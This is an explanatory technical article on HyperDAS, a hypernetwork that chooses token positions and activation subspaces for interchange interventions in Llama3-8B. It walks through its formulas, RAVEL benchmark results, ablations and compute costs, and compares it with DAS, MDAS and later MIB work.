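# HyperDAS: a hypernetwork that locates concepts in language model activations

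## The problem: finding where a model stores a concept

HyperDAS is a method for locating a concept, such as the country a city belongs to, inside the internal activations of a language model. Sun, Huang and colleagues at Stanford University, the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Confirm Labs and Ghent University presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. Earlier methods require a researcher to choose which token positions to examine in advance, or to try them one after another. HyperDAS uses a second neural network, the hypernetwork, to choose them. Given a plain-English description of the concept and two prompts, the hypernetwork picks both the token positions and the directions in activation space that carry the concept. The researcher still picks the layer. The language model under study, called the target model, stays frozen throughout.

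### Swapping activations between two prompts

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer adds an update to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. In Llama3-8B, the target model of the HyperDAS experiments, each vector consists of 4,096 numbers. A layer's output can reach later layers only through the residual stream, and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for looking for concepts there.

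Suppose a target model completes the base prompt "Vienna is in" with "Austria". A researcher wants to test whether the vector at "nna", the last token of "Vienna", carries the country after some layer, say the fifteenth. She runs the model on a counterfactual prompt, "I love Paris", and records the vector at "Paris" after that layer. She then runs the base prompt up to the same layer, overwrites the vector at "nna" with the recorded one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now produces "France", the vector at "nna" has a causal role in naming the country.

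This operation is called an interchange intervention. Many papers call it activation patching, but Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that this name also covers cruder edits, such as setting activations to zero or adding noise. An interchange intervention inserts only values that a real input produces. The main alternative is to train a classifier to predict the country from the vector. A good classifier shows that the vector contains the information, but the model may never use that information.

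Overwriting the entire vector, however, can change more than the country. The vector at "nna" may also encode Vienna's language, time zone and latitude, which the swap would replace with those of Paris. Isolating the country requires swapping only part of the vector.

### Distributed alignment search

A network can spread one concept over many neurons, the single coordinates of the vector, and use one neuron for many concepts. The obvious approach of checking neurons one at a time may therefore fail. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8,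 which gives the right answer in all four cases.

If the first neuron represents p, then swapping in its value from the counterfactual input should have the same effect as changing p to 1. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, the output should become "true". But the swap changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the output is still "false". If we first rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p, and swapping that coordinate changes the output to "true". The network does represent p separately, but along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron.

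Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of that paper, learns a suitable rotation from data. In the form that HyperDAS builds on, the intervention at one layer and one token position is

h ← h_base + Rᵀ(R h_cf − R h_base)

Here h_base and h_cf are the d-dimensional vectors from the base run and the counterfactual run. R is a k × d matrix with orthonormal rows: each has length one and all are perpendicular to one another. Every row is a direction in activation space. Multiplying a vector by R gives its k coordinates along these directions, so the bracket contains the difference between the two prompts in those coordinates. Rᵀ converts this difference back into a d-dimensional vector, and the formula adds it to the base vector. The result matches the counterfactual vector inside the subspace that the rows span, and the base vector in every perpendicular direction. With k = d the formula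 amounts to whole-state patching, that is, copying the entire vector. (Sun and colleagues speak of orthogonal columns. The formula as they print it needs the directions as rows, which is how Huang and colleagues define them.)

Training needs pairs of prompts and, for each pair, the output that should follow if the swap moves the concept and nothing else. The loss is

L = CE(M_swap(x_base), y)

where M_swap(x_base) is the target model's prediction for the base prompt after the swap, y is the counterfactual label and CE is cross-entropy. For Vienna and Paris, y is "France", and the loss is −log of the probability that the model assigns to "France". Gradient descent passes the error back through the frozen layers and adjusts R alone.

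Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They measured how often a swap in the network had the same effect as the corresponding swap in a two-step algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair. Agreement reached 100% with the best learned subspaces, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

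### The search that DAS leaves over

The formula applies to one vector at a time, and gradient descent on R cannot choose that vector. Geiger and colleagues set the location and the subspace size k by hand. In BERT, an early transformer language model, they examined only the special token used for the final classification, because a rotation matrix covering all tokens would have been too large.

Two prompts of ten tokens each allow 100 pairings of a base position with a counterfactual position, so a model with 32 layers has 3,200 candidate locations. Each location needs its own R, which takes about 50 seconds to train per 1,000 examples with k = 128 on a single graphics card, according to Huang and colleagues. At that rate, one pass over 1,000 examples at every location takes about 44 hours, for one concept and one value of k. Swapping activations at several tokens at once adds many more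 combinations. The best position for "Vienna is in" also has no fixed counterpart in a prompt with different wording.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed one part of this search, the choice of k. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, ordinary DAS would in principle need a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation together with a movable boundary b. For a single concept that occupies the first rotated coordinates, the share of coordinate i that comes from the counterfactual run is roughly

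m_i = sigmoid((b − i)/β)

which is close to 1 well below the boundary and close to 0 well above it. Because the transition is gradual, gradient descent can move b. The temperature β shrinks during training, so the transition sharpens, and at test time every share becomes exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to output whether a price lay between two bounds. In the successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions. The method replaced brute-force search only for the subspace size, although they describe it as replacing all the remaining brute-force steps. They still trained it separately in seven chosen layers and at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a web page on the same project, lists searching over groups of token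 representations as not yet possible.

Most researchers avoided the token search by intervening at the last token of the entity's name. In a model that processes text from left to right, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so "nna" is the first place where the whole name "Vienna" is available. Studies of factual recall by Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and their co-authors had also suggested that information about the entity collects at this token. But Sun and colleagues note, citing Meng's own results, that this rule of thumb fails for some entities. Huang and colleagues adopted it only to simplify their baselines and expected the best methods to use other tokens as well. In the MIB benchmark of 2025, Mueller and colleagues found DAS the best of the methods they compared for locating a causal variable, but on most tasks they still ran it layer by layer at a few token positions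 they had picked by hand.

### The RAVEL benchmark

Sun and colleagues evaluate HyperDAS on RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models). Huang and colleagues built this test to measure whether a method can find one attribute of an entity separately from the entity's other attributes. RAVEL covers 23 attributes of five types of entity.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
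|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

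Some templates are ordinary sentences and others imitate entries in a data file. The counterfactual prompt can also be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions an entity without querying any attribute, similar to "I love Paris". Before testing a method on a target model, Huang and colleagues keep mainly the entities and templates for which the model answers correctly, since there is little point in looking for knowledge the model lacks.

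Let E be the entity in the base prompt, E′ the entity in the counterfactual prompt, and A the attribute whose subspace the method swaps. A(E) is the correct value of A for E. The scores are then

Cause(A) = share of outputs equal to A(E′), when the base prompt queries A

Iso(A) = share of outputs equal to B(E), when the base prompt queries another attribute B, averaged over all such B

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

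If A is the country, the model should now complete "Vienna is in" with "France", which counts towards Cause. The same swap should leave "German" as the completion of "People in Vienna speak", which counts towards Iso. The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types. A perfect 100 may be impossible for any method, because the target model may not represent two attributes separately. Country and language proved hard to separate in Llama2-7B, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble with the same pairs.

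The plain DAS loss rewards only Cause. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term for Iso and named the result multi-task DAS (MDAS):

L = L_Cause(A) + average over all other attributes B of L_Iso(B)

Each L_Iso term is the cross-entropy against the original value B(E). These terms make MDAS disturb the other attributes far less than DAS does, but MDAS also changes the intended attribute less often. On cities that were absent from training, DAS had a Cause score of 73.0 and an Iso score of 51.3, while MDAS had 57.1 and 89.8.

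RAVEL divides its data in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout, so a method is tested on entities it wasn't trained on. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions but keeps the entities the same, so a method can memorize them. Simple linear classifiers trained on Llama2-7B's activations predicted nearly every attribute almost perfectly in the Context split, but in the Entity split their accuracy was 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and 0% for the past tense of a verb.

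### What a score of 50 means

These are the Disentangle scores that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for Llama2-7B, with all interventions at the last token of the entity:

| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. It reconstructs the vector imperfectly, so it can change the target model's output even when it swaps no important features.

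The Disentangle score is easy to misread, because an intervention that does nothing gets about 50. The model still answers "Austria", so Cause is 0, except on pairs where both entities share the attribute. Every other answer also stays the same, so Iso equals the target model's ordinary accuracy. For Llama2-7B, this was between 94% and 97% on the selected prompts, so doing nothing scores 47 to 49. Sun and colleagues report a similar result for a version of HyperDAS without a learned subspace, which scored 0.8 on Cause, 97.4 on Iso and 49.1 on Disentangle.

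MDAS's 60.1 is 11 to 13 points above the score for leaving the model alone. The sparse autoencoder does no better than leaving the model alone, and whole-state patching does clearly worse because it changes the other attributes along with the targeted one. Methods can also have similar average scores but fail in different ways. On unseen verbs, DAS and MDAS got almost the same Disentangle score, 51.8 and 49.5. DAS changed the targeted attribute in 52.3% of cases and left the others intact in 51.3%, while MDAS changed the targeted attribute in only 8.8% and left the others intact in 90.2%.

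## How HyperDAS chooses tokens and a subspace

HyperDAS recomputes the token positions and the matrix R for each pair of prompts. The example prompts are again "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", now with the description "the country of a city".

### Encoding the concept

The hypernetwork is a transformer with 8 blocks. It converts the words of the description into vectors using the target model's embedding table. Each block then updates these vectors, mainly through attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a query, compares it with a key at every position it can read from, and takes in a weighted average of the values at those positions.

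Each block has three attention steps and the usual feed-forward layer. The first step is self-attention among the tokens of the description. The next two are cross-attention steps, which take their queries from the description and their keys and values from the target model. One uses the target model's run on the base prompt, and the other uses its run on the counterfactual prompt. Both cover all layers of the target model, not just the layer of the intervention, so a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model provides 320 vectors to attend to.

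After the last block, HyperDAS keeps only the vector at the final token of the description. This vector, the concept encoding e, determines both the tokens and the subspace. It depends on the two prompts and the description, so it can change between prompt pairs. During training, a mask hides the part of the base prompt that names the queried attribute. Without the mask, the hypernetwork could learn when not to intervene instead of where the concept is.

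How large the hypernetwork must be, and whether it should start from a trained language model, depends on the task. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of the design to generate steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to make a model follow an instruction such as answering in C++ syntax. Its hypernetwork reads only one layer of one prompt's run. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it scored 0.549 out of 2 on unseen instructions with 2 blocks, 0.610 with 8 and 0.623 with 20. Starting from Gemma's weights instead of random ones raised the score from 0.582 to 0.623 on unseen instructions, and from 0.601 to 0.733 on familiar ones.

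For HyperDAS, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that copying the starting weights from Llama3-8B made no significant difference to training loss on the city data. The results may differ because the steering hypernetwork had to interpret up to 16,000 different instructions, while HyperDAS had to tell apart only six attributes in the city data.

### Scoring every pair of tokens

The encoding next serves as a query over pairs of tokens. Let h_base(b) be the target model's vector at base token b in the layer under study, and h_cf(c) its vector at counterfactual token c. HyperDAS joins the two end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix F, which brings the 8,192 numbers back to 4,096:

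g(b, c) = F [h_base(b); h_cf(c)]

Each base token also has the option of no intervention, for which g is simply h_base(b). The score of each option is

s(b, c) = (1 / (M√d)) · Σᵢ (e Qᵢ) · (g(b, c) Kᵢ)

Here Qᵢ and Kᵢ are the learned query and key matrices of attention head i, M = 32 is the number of heads, and d = 4,096 is the length of the vectors. For each base token, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights G(b, c) that sum to 1 across all counterfactual tokens and the no-intervention option. These weights form the intervention score matrix, which covers every pair of base and counterfactual tokens.

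Suppose, for illustration, that the weights for Vienna and Paris are:

| Base token | "I" | "love" | "Paris" | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vie" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "nna" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| "is" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| "in" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

HyperDAS then mixes the vectors for each base token in these proportions:

h_mix(b) = G(b, none) h_base(b) + Σ_c G(b, c) h_cf(c)

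The mixture for "nna" comes 72% from "Paris", 18% from "I" and "love" together, and 10% from "nna" itself. The mixture for "is" still comes 90% from its own vector.

In every row of the table, "I", "love" and "Paris" have weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 8. The published formula always produces such a fixed ratio. F and Kᵢ are linear, so the score of a pair is the sum of one number that depends on the base token and another that depends on the counterfactual token:

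s(b, c) = α(b) + γ(c)

The softmax compares the options for one base token at a time. All the pairs in a row have the same α(b), so α(b) affects how much weight goes to intervening at that base token, but not how "love" compares with "Paris". The formula therefore ranks the counterfactual tokens in the same order for every base token. It cannot give the most weight to one counterfactual token for "Vie" and to another for "nna", although that would be a natural way to align two multi-token names.

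### Turning a shared subspace

The encoding also determines which directions to swap. Generating R from scratch would mean producing 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers for each prompt pair and then making the rows perpendicular to one another. HyperDAS instead learns one matrix R′, the same for all concepts and prompts, and adjusts it with a single vector. A small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) converts e into a vector v of 4,096 numbers, from which HyperDAS builds the Householder reflection

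H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by H reverses its component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, like a mirror that stands at right angles to v. The matrix for the intervention is

R = R′H

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R remain perpendicular and of length one. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and chose k = 128.

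A case with three dimensions shows the effect. Let the rows of R′ be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so that R′ spans the first two axes, and let v = (1, 0, 1). Then vᵀv = 2, and

H = [0 0 −1; 0 1 0; −1 0 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. Multiplying R′ by H gives the rows (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). The reflection has replaced the first axis with the third, and R now spans the second and third axes.

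If the base vector is (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual vector is (5, 6, 7), their difference is (4, 4, 4). In the coordinates of R, this difference is (−4, 4). Rᵀ converts it back to (0, 4, 4), and adding that to the base vector gives (1, 6, 7). With R′ alone, the result would be (5, 6, 3). The minus sign in R cancels out because R and Rᵀ each apply it once.

The full method replaces the counterfactual vector in the DAS formula with h_mix(b) and applies the formula to every base token b. Where the no-intervention weight is 1, h_mix(b) equals h_base(b), so the formula leaves h_base(b) unchanged.

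### How far two subspaces can differ

In the example, the second axis belongs to the subspace both before and after the reflection because it is perpendicular to v. This overlap becomes very large at the size HyperDAS uses. Let v₁ be the vector for the country and v₂ the vector for the language. The directions in the k-dimensional subspace of R′ that are perpendicular to both vectors span at least k − 2 dimensions, because each condition removes at most one. Neither reflection moves these directions, so they belong to both the country subspace and the language subspace.

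With k = 128, any two subspaces that one trained HyperDAS can produce therefore share at least 126 dimensions. This follows from the published formula and holds for any training data. MDAS has no such restriction, since it learns a separate matrix for each attribute. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would almost certainly share no direction, and the space can hold 32 such subspaces that are all perpendicular to one another.

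Suppose HyperDAS intervenes at "nna" with the same mixture for both concepts. The country swap should turn "Austria" into "France", and the language swap should leave "Austria" alone. Both swaps replace the 126 common dimensions, so the difference in outcomes must come from the two remaining dimensions of each subspace. Those two dimensions may be enough to separate two attributes. But it would be a mistake to treat the whole 128-dimensional subspace as the place where the model stores the country, since nearly all of it is also in the language subspace. HyperDAS can also separate concepts by choosing different tokens or weights for them, because e also affects the scores.

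Sun and colleagues examined the vectors v that HyperDAS generated for the city data. Vectors for the same attribute were more alike than vectors for different attributes, and they formed visible clusters in a two-dimensional projection. The researchers suggest that the clusters might explain how HyperDAS disentangles attributes, by placing them in different subspaces. But all the vectors for one entity type were highly similar, so the subspaces are even closer than the number of dimensions they share implies. If v₁ and v₂ are at an angle φ to each other, every direction in one subspace lies within 2φ of some direction in the other. The vectors for latitude and longitude were especially close, and these attributes were already known to be hard to separate in Llama2-7B with supervised methods.

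Applying several reflections in a row would loosen the limit. *Adapters as representational hypotheses*, a post comparing fine-tuning methods, describes such chains as both orthogonal and low-rank, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles but change only a few directions. With m reflections per concept, the guaranteed overlap falls to k − 2m dimensions. At k = 128, removing the guarantee would take 64 reflections per concept.

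### Training with soft choices

HyperDAS works with weights during training because a hard choice of one token has no useful gradient. The weights let gradient descent adjust the hypernetwork, the scoring matrices, the MLP and R′ together. The main loss, L_RAVEL, is the DAS loss with a label that depends on the description. After the swap, the correct completion of "Vienna is in" is "France" if the description is "the country of a city", but remains "Austria" if it is "the latitude of a city". This one loss covers both goals that MDAS handles with separate terms. MDAS, as Huang and colleagues defined it, gives the two goals equal weight, whereas in HyperDAS the balance depends on the mix of training examples. The answer should change in 41% of the training examples for cities and 83% of those for verbs.

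This loss alone doesn't discourage the hypernetwork from spreading an intervention over many tokens. HyperDAS will have to pair tokens one to one at test time, so Sun and colleagues added a penalty. Let S(c) be the total weight that counterfactual token c receives from all the base tokens:

S(c) = Σ_b G(b, c)

L_sparse = (1/C) · Σ_c [S(c) if S(c) > 1, otherwise 0]

L = L_RAVEL + λ L_sparse

C is the number of counterfactual tokens. In the table above, "Paris" has a total of 0.24 + 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.12, which is over the limit, while "I" and "love" have 0.14 each. The penalty is 1.12/3, or about 0.37. If the weight between "Vie" and "Paris" were 0.10 instead of 0.24, the total would be 0.98 and the penalty would be zero.

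The sparsity weight λ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises linearly to 1.5. For a single model trained on all five entity types, it ranges from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half. The delay lets the hypernetwork find a stable solution with soft weights before the penalty pushes it towards single tokens. Training runs for 5 epochs. For the models trained on one entity type, the learning rate is between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the dataset.

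### Snapping the weights to yes or no

At test time, HyperDAS sets a weight to 1 if it is the highest in both its row and its column, and sets the others to 0. A base token left without a partner keeps its own vector. In the example table, only the 0.72 for "nna" and "Paris" meets both conditions. "Vie" also has more weight on "Paris" than on any other counterfactual token, but the weight for "nna" is higher in that column. As a result, "nna" receives values only from "Paris", and the other three tokens keep their own vectors.

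Sun and colleagues illustrate the step with the base prompt "Springfield is a city in the country of" and a counterfactual prompt about the official language of Macheng. The target model should answer "The United States" without an intervention and "China" after an intervention that swaps the country. The soft matrix spreads weight over several pairs of tokens, and snapping reduces it to a one-to-one alignment.

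Because the scoring formula is linear, the counterfactual tokens rank in the same order for every base token, so the highest pair weight in each row always falls in the same column. Only one base token can have the highest weight in that column, so, barring exact ties, at most one pair survives snapping. But the paper reports that HyperDAS selects multiple tokens 53% of the time. Either this figure counts tokens before snapping, or the implementation includes a nonlinear scoring step that the formula omits. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code, because the answer determines whether HyperDAS can intervene on several tokens at once.

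### Too little and too much sparsity

The sparsity weight needs careful tuning. Sun and colleagues compared three models trained on the occupation data: one without the sparsity loss, one with a suitable amount and one with too much. With soft weights, all three reached a Disentangle score of about 94%, but in different ways.

Without the sparsity loss, HyperDAS copies the last token of the counterfactual entity to most of the tokens in the base prompt. In the Vienna example, it would copy "Paris" into "Vie", "nna", "is" and "in". Later layers can then get the new country from many positions, and training never tests whether any one of them would be enough. This solution works when one counterfactual token can be paired with many base tokens, but it fails under strict one-to-one pairing, which removes the extra copies.

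When the sparsity loss is weighted too heavily, HyperDAS blends all the hidden states instead of selecting tokens. The penalty is meant to concentrate the weights, but it can allow them to spread out because L_sparse limits the total weight on each counterfactual token and doesn't require any single weight to be near 0 or 1. Suppose both prompts have ten tokens and every base token gives a weight of 0.1 to every counterfactual token. Each total S(c) is then 1, so the penalty is zero, even though every base token receives the average of all the counterfactual hidden states. A falling temperature like the one in Boundless DAS would push the token weights towards 0 or 1, but Sun and colleagues do not describe using one.

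The blended solution fails entirely after snapping because its effect depends on a mixture of many vectors, and its nearly equal weights give little basis for choosing which pair to keep. The soft scores were the same for all three models, so a good score during training is not evidence that HyperDAS has found a usable pair of tokens. Choosing λ therefore requires comparing scores after snapping and inspecting the weight matrices.

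## What HyperDAS scores on RAVEL, and at what cost

On RAVEL, HyperDAS scored almost nine points higher than MDAS, the best earlier method. Two of the five entity types account for most of this gain. Only HyperDAS could select which tokens to intervene on.

### The design of the comparison

Sun and colleagues used Llama3-8B as the target model and report each method's results at its best layer between 10 and 15. MDAS always intervened at the last token of the entity's name, such as "nna" in "Vienna". HyperDAS chose its own tokens, using snapped weights at test time. The researchers trained a separate HyperDAS for each entity type, on about 84,000 examples each, and one more for all five types together. Their dataset lists 20 of RAVEL's 23 attributes. For verbs, it leaves out definitions and pronunciation, so a method only has to separate the past tense from the third-person singular.

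HyperDAS was tested on new prompts about entities it had seen in training. Each training set contains as many entities as RAVEL has of that type (3,552 cities, for example), so it must include every entity in the test set. The test therefore resembles RAVEL's Context split, in which a method can memorize entities. It doesn't show whether HyperDAS can find the country of a city absent from training. These scores also aren't comparable with the 60.1 that MDAS reached on Llama2-7B, which was measured on unseen entities, with a different target model and more attributes.

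HyperDAS has two variants. The asymmetric variant can use different criteria to choose tokens in the base prompt and the counterfactual prompt. To train the symmetric variant, Sun and colleagues randomly switched the order in which the two prompts' vectors enter the scoring formula, which pushes HyperDAS to apply the same criteria to both. They reasoned that a concept's location should be the same whether one reads the concept or overwrites it.

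### Scores by entity type

Each cell gives Cause, then Iso. The last row is the average Disentangle score over the five types.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric | One asymmetric model for all types | One symmetric model for all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 47.6 / 92.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
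| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 54.8 |

The asymmetric variant's Disentangle score is higher than MDAS's by 19.0 points on verbs and 15.5 on cities, but only by 5.4 on occupations, 3.5 on physical objects and 0.5 on Nobel laureates. Verbs and cities account for almost four fifths of the total gain. On both, HyperDAS changes the targeted attribute more often and disturbs the other attributes less.

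On occupations, HyperDAS improves on MDAS only in Iso, and both methods change the targeted attribute in only half of the cases. On Nobel laureates, the two methods are effectively tied. If we treat the roughly 14,000 test examples as independent, the half-point difference has a sampling standard error of about half a point. Sun and colleagues report one score per cell, with no spread over repeated training runs, so this standard error leaves out variation between runs and understates the real uncertainty.

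The symmetric variant beats MDAS on cities and physical objects, where it also scores slightly higher than the asymmetric variant. It scores about one point below MDAS on Nobel laureates and occupations, and 14 points below on verbs. Its poor result on verbs accounts for 86% of the gap between the two variants' averages.

Training one asymmetric model for all entity types lowers the average score by about three points. (The printed average is 80.7, but the cells in that column average 81.7.) The single model does better than the specialized one on occupations, where Cause rises from 50.4 to 75.7 while Iso falls from 99.1 to 82.1. On Nobel laureates, it scores five points below MDAS. The single symmetric model changes the targeted attribute in only 2% to 22% of cases, depending on the entity type. Its average score of 54.8 is close to the roughly 50 that a method would get by leaving the target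 model unchanged.

### What each component contributes

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the asymmetric city model with one component missing:

| Version | Disentangle | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 82.4 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| No cross-attention | 76.1 | 68.2 | 83.9 |
| No learned subspace | 49.1 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| No hypernetwork | 31.0 | 15.1 | 46.9 |
| MDAS, for comparison | 66.9 | 55.8 | 77.9 |

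Without cross-attention, the hypernetwork can't read the target model's activations. The concept encoding then depends only on the description, so all prompt pairs with the same description get the same subspace, as in MDAS. According to the published formulas, token-pair scoring can still use the activations at the layer under study. This version beats MDAS by nine points on cities, so about 60% of HyperDAS's gain there doesn't depend on fitting the subspace to each prompt pair. Cross-attention adds another six points, mostly in Iso.

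The clusters of Householder vectors are consistent with this, since they suggest that the subspace depends mainly on the concept. But the projection that shows them includes only correct predictions, so we can't tell from it whether HyperDAS fails when it generates a vector in the wrong cluster.

For the version without a hypernetwork, Sun and colleagues replaced the transformer with a lookup table that stores a vector for each concept. This version scored 31.0, far below the score for doing nothing, probably because training failed to find good vectors for the table. The city data have six attributes. If each attribute has one fixed description, a hypernetwork without cross-attention also produces only six different encodings, and the table could store those same six vectors. The 45-point gap between these two versions would then have to come from training.

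Without a learned subspace, every intervention replaces the entire vector at the chosen token, including all the other attributes it encodes. In this setting, HyperDAS learned to almost never intervene on the target model, which is the right choice for 59% of the city training examples. A hypernetwork with access to the attribute queried in the base prompt could have done much better by swapping the vector only when the answer should change. The Cause score of 0.8 therefore suggests that the mask on the base prompt successfully hides that attribute from the hypernetwork.

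### Which tokens HyperDAS chooses at different layers

Sun and colleagues trained both methods on the cities data at 16 layers spread across the target model. Both scored highest around layer 15, with HyperDAS ahead at every layer. The researchers then examined layers 7, 15 and 29 more closely and recorded the token pair with the largest weight in each example.

In the counterfactual prompt, HyperDAS consistently took the new value from the city's name at all three layers. In the base prompt, the token it selected depended on the layer. At layer 7, it selected tokens erratically, including the special token that marks the beginning of the text. At layer 15, it usually selected the city's name, which matches the rule of thumb behind MDAS. At layer 29, it often selected punctuation, such as a curly brace in a prompt that imitates a data file.

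The change at layer 29 probably occurs because the target model has already moved information about the country from the city's name to later positions. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so few remain in which an intervention at "nna" could still affect the answer. The most obvious place to intervene at that depth would be the last token of the base prompt, where the model produces the answer, but HyperDAS can't select it because everything from the mention of the queried attribute to the end of the prompt is masked. This restriction may partly explain the odd choices at layer 29.

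Sun and colleagues note that researchers did not previously know that these punctuation tokens store attributes. Their experiment shows only that later layers respond to the country at that position, since copying a value from "Paris" into a brace produces "France". The brace may not have contained "Austria" before the swap.

### Compute and memory

One epoch of training on the country attribute takes 468,923 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) for HyperDAS, 2.4 times the 193,833 for MDAS. On hardware that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, the epoch takes 39 minutes for HyperDAS and 16 for MDAS.

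The MDAS figure covers only one token position, however, so whether HyperDAS saves compute depends on how many positions a researcher would otherwise try. Trying two positions with MDAS would still take less compute than HyperDAS, but trying three would take more. For two prompts of ten tokens each, running MDAS on all 100 pairs of positions would take 41 times as much compute as HyperDAS.

Llama3-8B itself takes up 16 GB of memory. HyperDAS needs another 52 GB regardless of the number of attributes, whereas MDAS needs another 4.1 GB for each one, so HyperDAS uses less memory for 13 or more attributes. For all 23 attributes in RAVEL, Sun and colleagues calculate a total of 110.3 GB for MDAS and 68 GB for HyperDAS.

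This saving applies only to a single model for all entity types, because no type has more than six attributes. The five separate models that produced the score of 84.7 each need more memory than MDAS would for the same attributes. The saving also depends on training MDAS on all attributes at the same time. Training them one after another would take 20.1 GB at any moment.

The researcher still has to choose the layer, and each layer needs its own training run, so trying 16 layers takes 16 times as much compute as trying one. Tuning the subspace size and the sparsity weight requires more runs.

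Researchers commonly run DAS at several token positions and keep the best, but Sun and colleagues didn't do this with MDAS. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the nine-point gain comes from choosing tokens and how much from other differences, such as training one network on several attributes together.

### HyperDAS beside later work

Several later studies use RAVEL or try to shorten the same search, but none of those discussed here reports a score for HyperDAS. Its lead over MDAS in 2025 therefore does not show that it is the best method now.

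The MIB benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, has a track for locating causal variables. The track includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, and uses Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B for this task. Half of the base prompts query the attribute under intervention, so making no intervention scores about 50 here as well. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, DAS reached 83 for the continent, 70 for the language and 64 for the country. Whole-state patching reached 62, 57 and 53, respectively. For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. They did not include HyperDAS among their baselines, although Huang and Geiger worked on both projects.

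MIB also accepts outside submissions, and a 2025 competition used it to compare new methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal-variable track. The team extended DAS with nonlinear functions that operate only during training. One version passes the learned features through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small feed-forward network. With tanh alone, the best-layer scores on Llama-3.1 8B rose to 89 for continent, 79 for language and 79 for country. The version with the network did no better on RAVEL.

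The 15-point gain on the country came from changing how DAS learns its features, without a hypernetwork. It is about as large as HyperDAS's gain over MDAS on cities, though the target models, attributes and baselines differ. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible methods can find features that the target model doesn't contain, and they ask for further checks.

HyperDAS would not fit easily into this competition because it computes a new subspace for each prompt pair. Participants could choose different tokens for each example, but they had to upload one trained transformation per causal variable. The version of HyperDAS without cross-attention would be easier to submit because it keeps one subspace per description.

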